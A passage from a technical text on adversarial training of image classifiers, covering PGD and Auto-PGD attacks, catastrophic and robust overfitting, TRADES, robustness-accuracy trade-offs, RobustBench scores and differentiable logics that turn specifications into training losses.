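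A search can stop improving before it finds the worst input, even with extra effort. *MemLoss* (2025) concludes that its attack on a CIFAR-10 network was close to full strength because more steps or restarts lowered the network's accuracy under attack only slightly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with seven different step sizes. The runs tended to level off, but a better search reached a higher loss on the same networks.

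A more direct test asks how much the search could still gain. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a measure for this. At the current point x, with gradient g, it is the largest value of g·(x′ − x) over all points x′ in the ball, which is the further rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts. For an ℓ∞ ball around x̂ it equals

εΣ|gᵢ| − g·(x − x̂)

The value is never negative, and it is zero when no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. A positive value can therefore indicate that the search stopped too early, but the value is also zero at peaks lower than the highest one.

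### What Auto-PGD changes

Croce and Hein criticise ordinary PGD for using a fixed step size regardless of how many steps are available or whether progress has stalled. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε so that it explores the whole ball. Each move combines 75% of the newly computed step with 25% of the previous move, which gives the search momentum. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so they become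 more frequent as the search narrows.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, all using cross-entropy, on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. But its average advantage over the most reliable fixed-step version was small. Average accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version.

Changing the loss made a larger difference. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stalls. On one CIFAR-10 network, this happened to almost every entry of the gradient. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradients and exposed far more adversarial examples, without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.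 It divides the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With this loss, Auto-PGD lowered the average accuracy on the 43 networks to 48.5%.

Restarts are also more useful when each one uses a different loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) describes MultiTargeted, an attack that picks a different wrong class at each restart and raises that class's score relative to the true class's score. In a toy example with small pockets of violations, two restarts of ordinary PGD succeeded 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeded. In a different toy example, ordinary PGD succeeded only 25% of the time.

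Even Auto-PGD needs far more steps on some images than on others. When Liang and colleagues let it run for up to 500 steps on CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on larger photographs, it often found its best point after the default limit in Croce and Hein's software. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, trained with 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 restarts, then doubled the steps for testing. They warn that an attack may fail because its settings are poor, not because the network is robust.

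### From the worst input to the weight update

Once the search has found a bad input, training has to change the parameters θ so that the worst-case loss falls. Write this loss as φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x̂ + δ, y). Its gradient looks hard to compute, because a change in θ also changes which input is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that this second effect can be ignored if the loss is smooth and a single change δ* is the worst:

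∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x̂ + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed

We can hold δ* fixed when differentiating with respect to θ because δ* already maximizes the loss. A small change in θ may move δ* slightly, but the loss is flat near δ* in every direction in which δ* can move freely, so this movement doesn't change the loss to first order. For example, suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1, and θ = 0.3. The maximum is at δ = θ and equals θ²/2, whose derivative is θ = 0.3. Differentiating the original loss with δ held fixed gives δ, which is also 0.3 at the maximum.

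If the search stops at δ = 0.1 instead, the computed gradient is 0.1, a third of the correct value. The update still goes in the right direction here, but it is smaller. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (2022) proves, as part of its convergence analysis, that a sufficiently accurate search gives a gradient close to the correct one.

A poor search can leave training with a zero gradient. Liang and colleagues give an example with a single ReLU: the loss is max(0, θx)², x lies between −1 and 1, and θ = 1. The worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. At x = 0, the loss and its gradients with respect to x and θ are all zero, so a search that starts there does not move and training does not change θ. The same is true of every negative x, so a random start fails half the time.

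Mądry and colleagues make a more modest argument for training on imperfect maxima. A local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. The update may not help at a worse input elsewhere in the ball.

Even when the search finds a worst input exactly, a small step against the gradient at that input can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues took Danskin's theorem to mean that such a step always lowers it, but Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The problem arises when several inputs tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has two parameters and two equally bad inputs, A and B, where the gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of 0.01 times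 the gradient at A, taken downhill, lowers the loss at A by 0.05 but raises the loss at B by 0.03, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of the same multiple against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses by 0.01.

As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the right direction depends on all the worst inputs, and finding it means choosing a suitable mixture of their gradients. Near-ties may well be common, because Mądry and colleagues found peaks of similar height in a ball that were about as far apart as random points. On CIFAR-10, the method that Latorre and colleagues built on such mixtures gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training performed better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values), and Latorre and colleagues say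 current theory cannot explain why.

### A violation that the search misses

A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to defeat a gradient search. Let its margin, the true class's score minus the highest other score, be

m(x) = 0.5 − 10·max(0, x − 0.3)

The data point is x = 0 and ε = 0.4, so the ball runs from −0.4 to 0.4. The network answers correctly wherever the margin m(x) is positive. The margin is constant at 0.5 up to x = 0.3, then falls steeply, reaching zero at x = 0.35 and −0.5 at x = 0.4, so every input in the ball above 0.35 is an adversarial example.

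A search that starts at the data point and tries to lower the margin has a gradient of zero, so FGSM does not move, and neither does PGD, whatever its step size or number of steps. Auto-PGD does not move either, because a step of zero is still zero when halved or doubled. All three methods therefore find no violation. The measure of remaining gain is also zero, which would suggest that the search had finished successfully.

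A random start helps only if it lands between 0.3 and 0.4, where the margin slopes and the gradient leads to 0.4. This stretch has length 0.1 in a ball of length 0.8, so the probability is 12.5%. Ten independent restarts therefore find the violation with probability 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. Reaching 99% takes 35 restarts. Random sampling without gradients does worse, because a sample finds the violation only if it lands above 0.35, and ten samples succeed only 48% of the time.

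The odds fall quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose that the network has three inputs, each with the same range, and that the margin drops only when all three exceed 0.3:

m(x) = 0.5 − 10·max(0, min(x₁, x₂, x₃) − 0.3)

The margin at the corner where all three inputs equal 0.4 is still −0.5, but the probability that a random start has a useful gradient is now 0.125³, or about 0.2%. Ten restarts succeed 2% of the time, and a thousand succeed 86%.

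The strongest evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst inputs is that Mądry and colleagues reached similar losses from many random starts. With 100,000 starts around each image and no outliers, it is very unlikely that even one start in a thousand leads to a much higher peak. But suppose that a search reaches a peak only if it starts in the upper half of the range of each of 20 particular pixels. About one start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 restarts would all miss the peak with probability 91%. Restarts alone cannot settle whether trained networks have such peaks.

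If a search finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. A search that finds none does not prove that none exist, because the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the highest loss in the region. In the one-input example, a search from the centre finds a lowest margin of 0.5 when the true minimum is −0.5. To rule out violations, a method must compute an upper bound on the loss, as verifiers and certified training do. Adversarial training minimises the lower bound, which can fall either because the violations have gone or because the network has become harder to search.

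## Running adversarial training: choices, costs and failures

Anyone who runs adversarial training needs a second, stronger attack to monitor the one used in training, because a falling loss does not show that the violations are gone. They also have to choose a loss, a number of attack steps and a supply of training images. Choices that improve robustness often increase computing time or reduce accuracy on unperturbed images.

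### The training loop and its cost

For images under ℓ∞, with k attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, the loop is:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with classes y:
        δ = random point in the box from -ε to ε
        repeat k times:                          # inner maximisation
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = clip(δ + α·sign(g), -ε, ε)       # stay in the ball
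            δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) - x            # stay a legal image
        h = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ = θ - η·h                              # outer minimisation
    attack held-out images with a stronger PGD
    save θ if accuracy under this attack is the best so far
return the saved θ
```

On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the common settings of ε = 8/255 and ten steps of size α = 2/255. Ten steps can move a pixel by 20/255, more than the 16/255 width of the box of allowed perturbations, so the search can reach any corner of the box from any starting point inside it.

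Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. The parameter update needs one more of each, as in ordinary training, so k attack steps add about k forward and backward passes per batch. The added computation is slightly less than that, because the attack steps don't need parameter gradients. If a forward pass, a backward pass to the input and the computation of parameter gradients each take one unit of compute, ordinary training takes 3 units per batch and ten-step adversarial training takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or 7.7 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues put the factor at 9 for ten-step training. They use the TRADES loss, which also needs the network's output and parameter gradients on the unchanged images, bringing the total to 27 units by the same count.

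### Weighting accuracy against stability

The TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the unchanged image plus β times the largest KL divergence in the ball, where β is the weight otherwise written as 1/λ. At β = 0 this is ordinary training. As β grows, training lowers the network's confidence on clean images to keep its output stable. With an extremely large β, the network would give nearly the same output for every input in a ball, whether or not that output was right.

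Suppose a two-class network could give an image's true class a probability of either 0.95 on the clean image and 0.60 at the worst point in the ball, or 0.80 and 0.75. The first option has a cross-entropy of 0.05 and a divergence of 0.33, and the second has 0.22 and 0.007. The TRADES loss is lower for the first option when β is below about 0.53 and lower for the second when β is above it. At the usual values of 5 or 6, the second option has a much lower loss.

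TRADES also has to start its inner search from a slightly shifted image. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the original data point, so its gradient there is zero and a search that started there would never move.

It is not clear that TRADES gives more robustness than the plain adversarial loss. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) trained the same networks with both losses on CIFAR-10. With an 18-layer network, TRADES raised accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 48.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 79.6%. But under an attack that targets the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy, the gain was only one percentage point. With a larger network, TRADES gave lower accuracy on clean inputs and under both attacks.

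The weight β is hard to choose because it has no natural unit. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, instead limits the ordinary loss to a chosen value ρ and minimises the adversarial loss within that limit, while the algorithm adjusts the weight during training. On two CIFAR-10 networks, raising ρ lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, so the user still has to decide how much clean accuracy to trade for robust accuracy.

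### Cheaper searches

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that a single backward pass can provide the gradients for both the input and the parameters. Their method trains on each batch m times in a row. Every pass updates the parameters and the perturbation, which carries over to the next pass. To keep the total computation near that of ordinary training, the method runs for 1/m as many epochs. The drawback is that the network changes during the search for a perturbation.

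*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) went further and used a single FGSM step from a random point in the ball. Both this method and "free" training score only slightly lower than PGD training on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks, and lowers a score if another attack does more damage. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' PGD training scores 44.0% under attack, "free" training scores 41.5% with the same architecture, and the one-step method scores 43.2% with a smaller network.

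One-step training can also save time when the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), a one-step method with a smoothed loss trained a CIFAR-100 network in 1 hour 5 minutes and reached 52.2% accuracy against attacks on ten pixels. A standard multi-step method took 4 hours 27 minutes and reached 41.6%. The best multi-step run reached 55.3% but took 5 hours 40 minutes.

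### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training sometimes fails suddenly. The network becomes almost perfectly resistant to FGSM but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD, often within a single epoch. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

FGSM jumps straight to the edge of the ball, so training only ever penalises errors there. A network can satisfy this training by bending its loss so that the edge is safe and the interior is not. For instance, suppose that along the direction FGSM chooses, the margin of the true class is

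m(t) = 0.5 − 4t(1 − t)

where t is the distance from the data point as a share of ε. The margin falls at first, so FGSM moves in this direction, but at t = 1 it is back at 0.5 and the answer is correct. Halfway there it is −0.5, and every point between about 15% and 85% of the way is an adversarial example. PGD with steps of 0.25ε finds one on its first step. FGSM returns a point with the same loss as the original image, so the parameter update does nothing to remove the violations.

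*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 (a 28-layer network ten times the usual width). The figures are averages over three runs, and "attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack at the ε used in training.

| Training attack | Clean, ε = 4/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Attacked, ε = 8/255 |
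|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.9% | 61.6% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 86.6% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 35.8% |
| N-FGSM | 86.3% | 59.8% | 74.7% | 41.7% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 85.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 42.4% |

Plain FGSM training works well at ε = 4/255, but at 8/255 it produces a network with no robustness. That network also has the best clean accuracy in the table, so a researcher who checked only clean accuracy would choose it over the robust ones.

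Some remedies change the point at which training measures the loss. A random start spreads the training points through more of the ball, but at larger radii the random-start method also fell to 0% in the same experiments. N-FGSM adds stronger noise to the image before the step. ℓp-FGSM uses no noise and replaces the ℓ∞ box with an ℓp ball, so pixels with larger gradients move further instead of all moving by ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) proposes a penalty that applies when the network's gradient at the image points in a different direction from its gradient at a random point nearby. This keeps the loss close to linear, so the linear approximation that FGSM uses stays accurate. A precaution that takes less computation is to run PGD on a few batches during training and return to an earlier copy of the network if accuracy collapses.

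### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes a slower failure in multi-step training. Accuracy under attack on held-out images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines for the rest of training, while accuracy under attack on the training images keeps rising. The network is learning to resist changes to the images it trains on, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images.

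The effect surprised researchers because ordinary networks can usually train long after they fit their data without losing test accuracy. It appeared on four image data sets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. An engineer can tell the two failures apart by running PGD on both training and held-out images:

| Measurement during training | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the training attack, training images | jumps towards 100% | rises steadily |
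| Accuracy under PGD, training images | collapses to near zero | rises steadily |
| Accuracy under PGD, held-out images | collapses to near zero | peaks, then declines slowly |
| Clean accuracy, held-out images | stays high or jumps | usually keeps improving |

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the highest held-out accuracy under attack, as the loop above does. Rice and colleagues found that this early stopping matched the gains of nearly every improvement on PGD training published by then. Other common remedies, such as stronger penalties on the parameters or altered copies of the training images, did not do significantly better than early stopping when used alone. On RobustBench, their early-stopped network scores 53.4% and the original TRADES network scores 53.1%. The comparison is not exact, because the early-stopped network is twice as wide and the TRADES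 network was trained with a slightly smaller ε.

When an older comparison uses one method's last epoch and another's best, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the choice of epoch. The held-out images used to choose the best epoch must be separate from the test images, because choosing it on the test set inflates the score.

More training data delays robust overfitting but does not always remove it. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss oscillated during large-scale training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and links the oscillation to robust overfitting.

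### Robustness to most changes instead of all

An engineer may not need resistance to the single worst change if inputs are altered by noise rather than by an attacker. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network's output is still correct after a random change drawn from a stated distribution. It is similar to constraint accuracy, but the distribution need not be uniform over a ball. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standard benchmark for it.

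There are several ways to train for this goal. Training on images with random noise added minimises the average loss over random changes, while adversarial training minimises the maximum loss. Robey minimises the average loss over the worst few percent of changes, which falls between the two.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. This means the share of random changes that cause a wrong answer is at most the average loss over all the random changes, divided by 0.693. The reasoning is the same as for worst-case losses.

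Probabilistic adversarial training (PAT) changes each image with gradient steps that raise the loss, adding random noise at each step and penalising distance from the original. It then gives changed images with higher losses less weight in the update. With exact weights and enough samples per image, the update provably approaches the gradient of the average loss under random noise, so PAT would have the same goal as plain noise training. In practice, PAT draws one sample per image and uses much milder weights, so it remains closer to adversarial training.

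The following results are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness to smaller and larger random changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Random changes, scale 0.1 | Random changes, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| FGSM | 87.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
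| PAT | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

PAT scored 3.6 points higher than PGD training against the larger random changes, but 13.3 points lower against PGD attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call this drop nominal, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who expects an attacker. PAT's advantage against random changes was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With a larger network, it withstood 67.1% of the larger random changes, compared with 59.0% for PGD training, but its accuracy under PGD attacks was 17.3%, compared with 24.0% for PGD training.

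The FGSM row is another case of catastrophic overfitting. That network withstands 89% of the smaller random changes and essentially no PGD attacks.

The evidence that PAT's weights cause its gains is weak. With the suggested setting, raising an image's loss from 0.5 to 5 lowers its weight by less than half a percent. Removing the weights lowered the 67.1% figure to 64.0%, but made no real difference for the smaller network on CIFAR-100. Variation between training runs could explain differences like these.

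### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust networks almost always make more errors on unchanged images than ordinary networks do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where accuracy was available for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, ℓ∞-robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. For networks robust within a small ℓ2 ball, the average gap on CIFAR-10 was 4.0 points. The ordinary figures come from published sources with different training recipes, so part of each gap may have other causes. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) avoids much of this problem by training the same networks with and without adversarial training, and reports that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 10%.

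Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which the loss is unavoidable (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2019). The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the many weak features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

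With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the same classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses the sign of the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into a negative number.

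No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high accuracy under attack in this example. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features look like those of class −1. They make up 5% of class −1 inputs without an attack and 95% of class +1 inputs under attack. A classifier has to give both groups the same answer, and each answer of −1 that raises clean accuracy lowers accuracy under attack by up to 19 times as much. Tsipras and colleagues use this to prove that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More data would not help, because the limit holds even when the distributions are known exactly.

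The TRADES paper's example of classes in alternating strips leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that the ball around every input reaches into the other class. Both examples prove that a trade-off can exist, but they don't show how much of the loss on real images comes from it.

Results with extra data suggest that much of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 was not lost to an unavoidable trade-off with robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) used the same architecture with and without additional real images. According to RobustBench, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and accuracy under attack from 57.1% to 65.9%. Both could not have risen if the network trained without the extra images had already been at the limit of such a trade-off.

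The most robust networks now reach about 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a point below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. This difference understates the loss in accuracy, because the robust networks are larger and trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust networks trail the best ordinary one by 21 points on average, so extra data has not eliminated the gap on problems with more classes.

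Two networks can also be combined. *MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, so the user can adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness without retraining either. RobustBench lists it at 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% under attack.

### Generated images and larger networks

Real images that resemble CIFAR-10 are scarce, so researchers now train on images from generative models. Image quality matters as well as quantity. With WideResNet-28-10, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million generated images and reached 63.4% accuracy under attack on RobustBench. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 20 million images from a newer generator and reached 67.3%.

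These gains may not fully carry over to new images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test images most similar to generated training images benefited most. Training on only the 1% of generated images most similar to the test images could give about the same robustness as training on the full set. A benchmark score could therefore rise because the generator produces near-copies of test images.

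Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far data and size could take the method. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images from seven generator settings, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect generated images, their main formula is

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. For imperfect images, B and E depend on the generator's quality.

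The fit showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images for its computing budget. With the same budget, a network less than a third the size, trained on more images, beat it by about one point, reaching 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 to 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images.

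The same formulas predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They also predict that training a network to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The study's best network was trained with somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. These predictions extrapolate over almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so a better architecture or training method could make them obsolete.

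To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the others correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable or had produced a picture of something else. On these images, the ball of radius 8/255 crosses a true class boundary. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

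This was a small study by people who knew its purpose, but its finding implies that a leaderboard score of 100% at this ε would not be a sensible goal and that some of the remaining errors come from the specification.

### The best scores in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 73.7% robust accuracy. A version with an added operator called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features, scores 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the operator lowers this to 73.1%, below the original network's score.

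For ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, Bunzel reports that the leaderboard's best score in July 2026 was 62.1% under AutoAttack, with 78.8% clean accuracy. That network also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its score too.

Two papers outside the leaderboard report much higher figures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% with a one-billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion web images. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on small images with one attack step, then briefly on full-size images with three. Using three steps in the first stage would have doubled that stage's computation. On a smaller network, the two-stage schedule needed a quarter of the computation of full-size training, and its accuracy was 2.0 points lower under PGD and 2.5 points lower on clean images. The second stage raised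 accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%.

Wu, Huang and colleagues reported a slightly higher ImageNet score in 2025, 71.5% under AutoAttack, by combining larger networks with generated images.

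## Turning a logical specification into a training loss

The cross-entropy loss used in adversarial training suits requirements about the true class, but an engineer may have other requirements. For example, two outputs of a controller may both have to stay below a limit, or an image classifier may have to treat a car as more like a truck than a dog. A differentiable logic translates such requirements into losses, so the engineer doesn't have to invent a new loss each time.

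A specification has the form "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network. A search for violations handles the "for all", and P describes the region to search. The remaining part to translate into a loss is Q, a condition on the network's outputs at a single input. Each comparison in Q becomes a number, and then each "and", "or", "not" and "implies" becomes an operation on those numbers.

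### Comparisons become numbers

Suppose an output u must be at most 1 but is currently 3. The truth value "false" has no gradient, so the logic replaces it with a number that changes as u moves towards the limit.

DL2 turns the constraint x ≤ y into max(x − y, 0). For u ≤ 1, this gives 2 when u = 3, 0.5 when u = 1.5, and 0 for every u up to 1. The result is zero when the constraint is satisfied and grows as the violation gets larger, so training can use it directly as a loss.

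Fuzzy logics, which are much older than neural network training, give every statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The loss is then one minus the truth. These logics usually have no rule for comparing two numbers, so Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, adapted a rule from Ślusarz and colleagues. In the simpler form that Flinkow and colleagues used in 2024, the truth of x ≤ y is

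1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|)

With u = 3 and a limit of 1, the truth is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The rule measures relative differences, so 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 both have a truth of 0.976, while their DL2 losses are 1 and 1,000. However, it works badly on raw scores, which can be negative. If x is positive and y is negative, x − y equals |x| + |y|, so the truth is 0 however far apart they are. The gradient is then zero, so it gives no direction for training.

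Two other logics use signed numbers, which also show the margin by which a comparison holds. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), published in 2026, turns x ≤ y into x − y. For u = 3 this gives 2, as in DL2, but for u = 0.5 it gives −0.5 instead of 0. The variant based on signal temporal logic (STL) uses y − x, so positive values mean the comparison is satisfied, and training minimises the negative of the result.

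### "And" and "or" become operations

DL2 translates "and" into a sum of losses and "or" into a product. Because the losses are non-negative, the sum is zero only if every part is zero, while the product is zero if any part is. If two comparisons have losses of 2 and 1, their "and" has a loss of 3 and their "or" has a loss of 2.

The table gives the rules for two parts with values a and b. In QLL, p is a positive number that the user chooses.

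| Logic | Values | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 is true, larger is worse | a + b | a·b |
| Gödel | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |
| Product | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | a·b | a + b − a·b |
| STL variant | positive is true | a weighted formula, given below | "not" applied to the "and" of the negated parts |
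| QLL | 0 or less is true | (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p)·log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) |

The STL variant comes from Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. Signal temporal logic expresses requirements over time, such as "always stay clear of the wall" and "eventually reach the door". "Always" is an "and" over all the time steps and "eventually" is an "or", so rules for "and" and "not" are enough to build the rest. For parts with values ρ₁ to ρₘ, let m be the smallest value and let rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m be the relative distance of part i from it. With a constant ν > 0, the "and" is

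- Σ ρᵢ·e^(−νrᵢ) / Σ e^(−νrᵢ) if m is positive,
- m·Σ e^((1+ν)rᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ) if m is negative,
- 0 if m is zero.

The result always has the same sign as the smallest value, so the formula counts as satisfied exactly when every part does. The case m = 0 causes problems in practice because, when classification robustness is written as a comparison with every class, the true class always ties with itself. Flinkow and colleagues therefore could not use this form of the requirement with the STL variant in their 2026 experiments.

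QLL measures violations, so the most violated part has the largest value. Its "and" is a smooth version of max and its "or" is a smooth version of min, with the number p setting how close the approximations are. For violations of 2 and 1, the "and" is 2.31 at p = 1 and 2.001 at p = 5, and it approaches 2 as p grows.

For classification robustness, QLL's rule produces a familiar loss. If zᵢ is the score of class i and zᵧ that of the true class, each comparison has the value zᵢ − zᵧ. At p = 1, the "and" over all the classes is

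log Σ exp(zᵢ − zᵧ)

This is exactly the cross-entropy loss. At p = 5, it is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on scores multiplied by five. Logical training for this property can therefore use the same loss as ordinary adversarial training. DL2's loss is instead the sum of the amounts by which other classes outscore the true one.

### "Not" and "implies"

For "not", the signed logics change a to −a, and fuzzy logics usually use 1 − a. In Gödel and product logic, some authors instead use a "not" that is 1 when a is 0 and 0 otherwise. This function is constant for all positive a, so it has no useful gradient.

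DL2 has no operation for "not". It gives every satisfied comparison a loss of 0, so the loss doesn't show how far the comparison was from failing. DL2 therefore rewrites the formula to remove "not" before translating it. "Not (x ≤ y)" becomes y < x, which DL2 treats as "y ≤ x and y ≠ x". The loss for y ≠ x is a fixed constant if they are equal and zero otherwise.

Implications matter because most background knowledge has the form "if A, then B". DL2 rewrites this as "(not A) or B", while fuzzy logics have several competing rules for implication. Suppose the premise has truth a = 0.9 and the conclusion has truth b = 0.2, so the implication is mostly false. The gradients below show how the truth of the implication changes when a or b increases slightly.

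| Implication | Rule | Truth | Gradient for the premise | Gradient for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.30 | −1 | 1 |
| Goguen, used in product logic | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.22 | −0.25 | 1.11 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | −0.8 | 0.9 |

Training can fix a violated implication by making its conclusion more true or its premise less true. Under the Gödel rule, training never changes the premise. Flinkow and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because training data often contain far more negative examples than positive ones, and for negative examples the premise should become less true.

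Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues in 2023 show how much the choice of rule can matter. They trained classifiers of everyday images on constraints such as "if the image may be a car, then 'truck' must be at least as probable as 'dog'". An ordinary network satisfied the constraint on 48.7% of images. Training raised this to 52.2% with DL2, 80.5% with the Reichenbach rule and 81.6% with the Gödel rule. On images of clothing, however, the Gödel rule lowered test accuracy from 77.6% to 63.5%, while the Reichenbach rule lowered it only to 76.8% and satisfied the constraint slightly more often. These rankings are fragile because they depend on the weight given to the logical loss. Flinkow and colleagues chose that weight separately for each rule from 15 values, and warned that a poor choice could make a bad rule look better than a good one.

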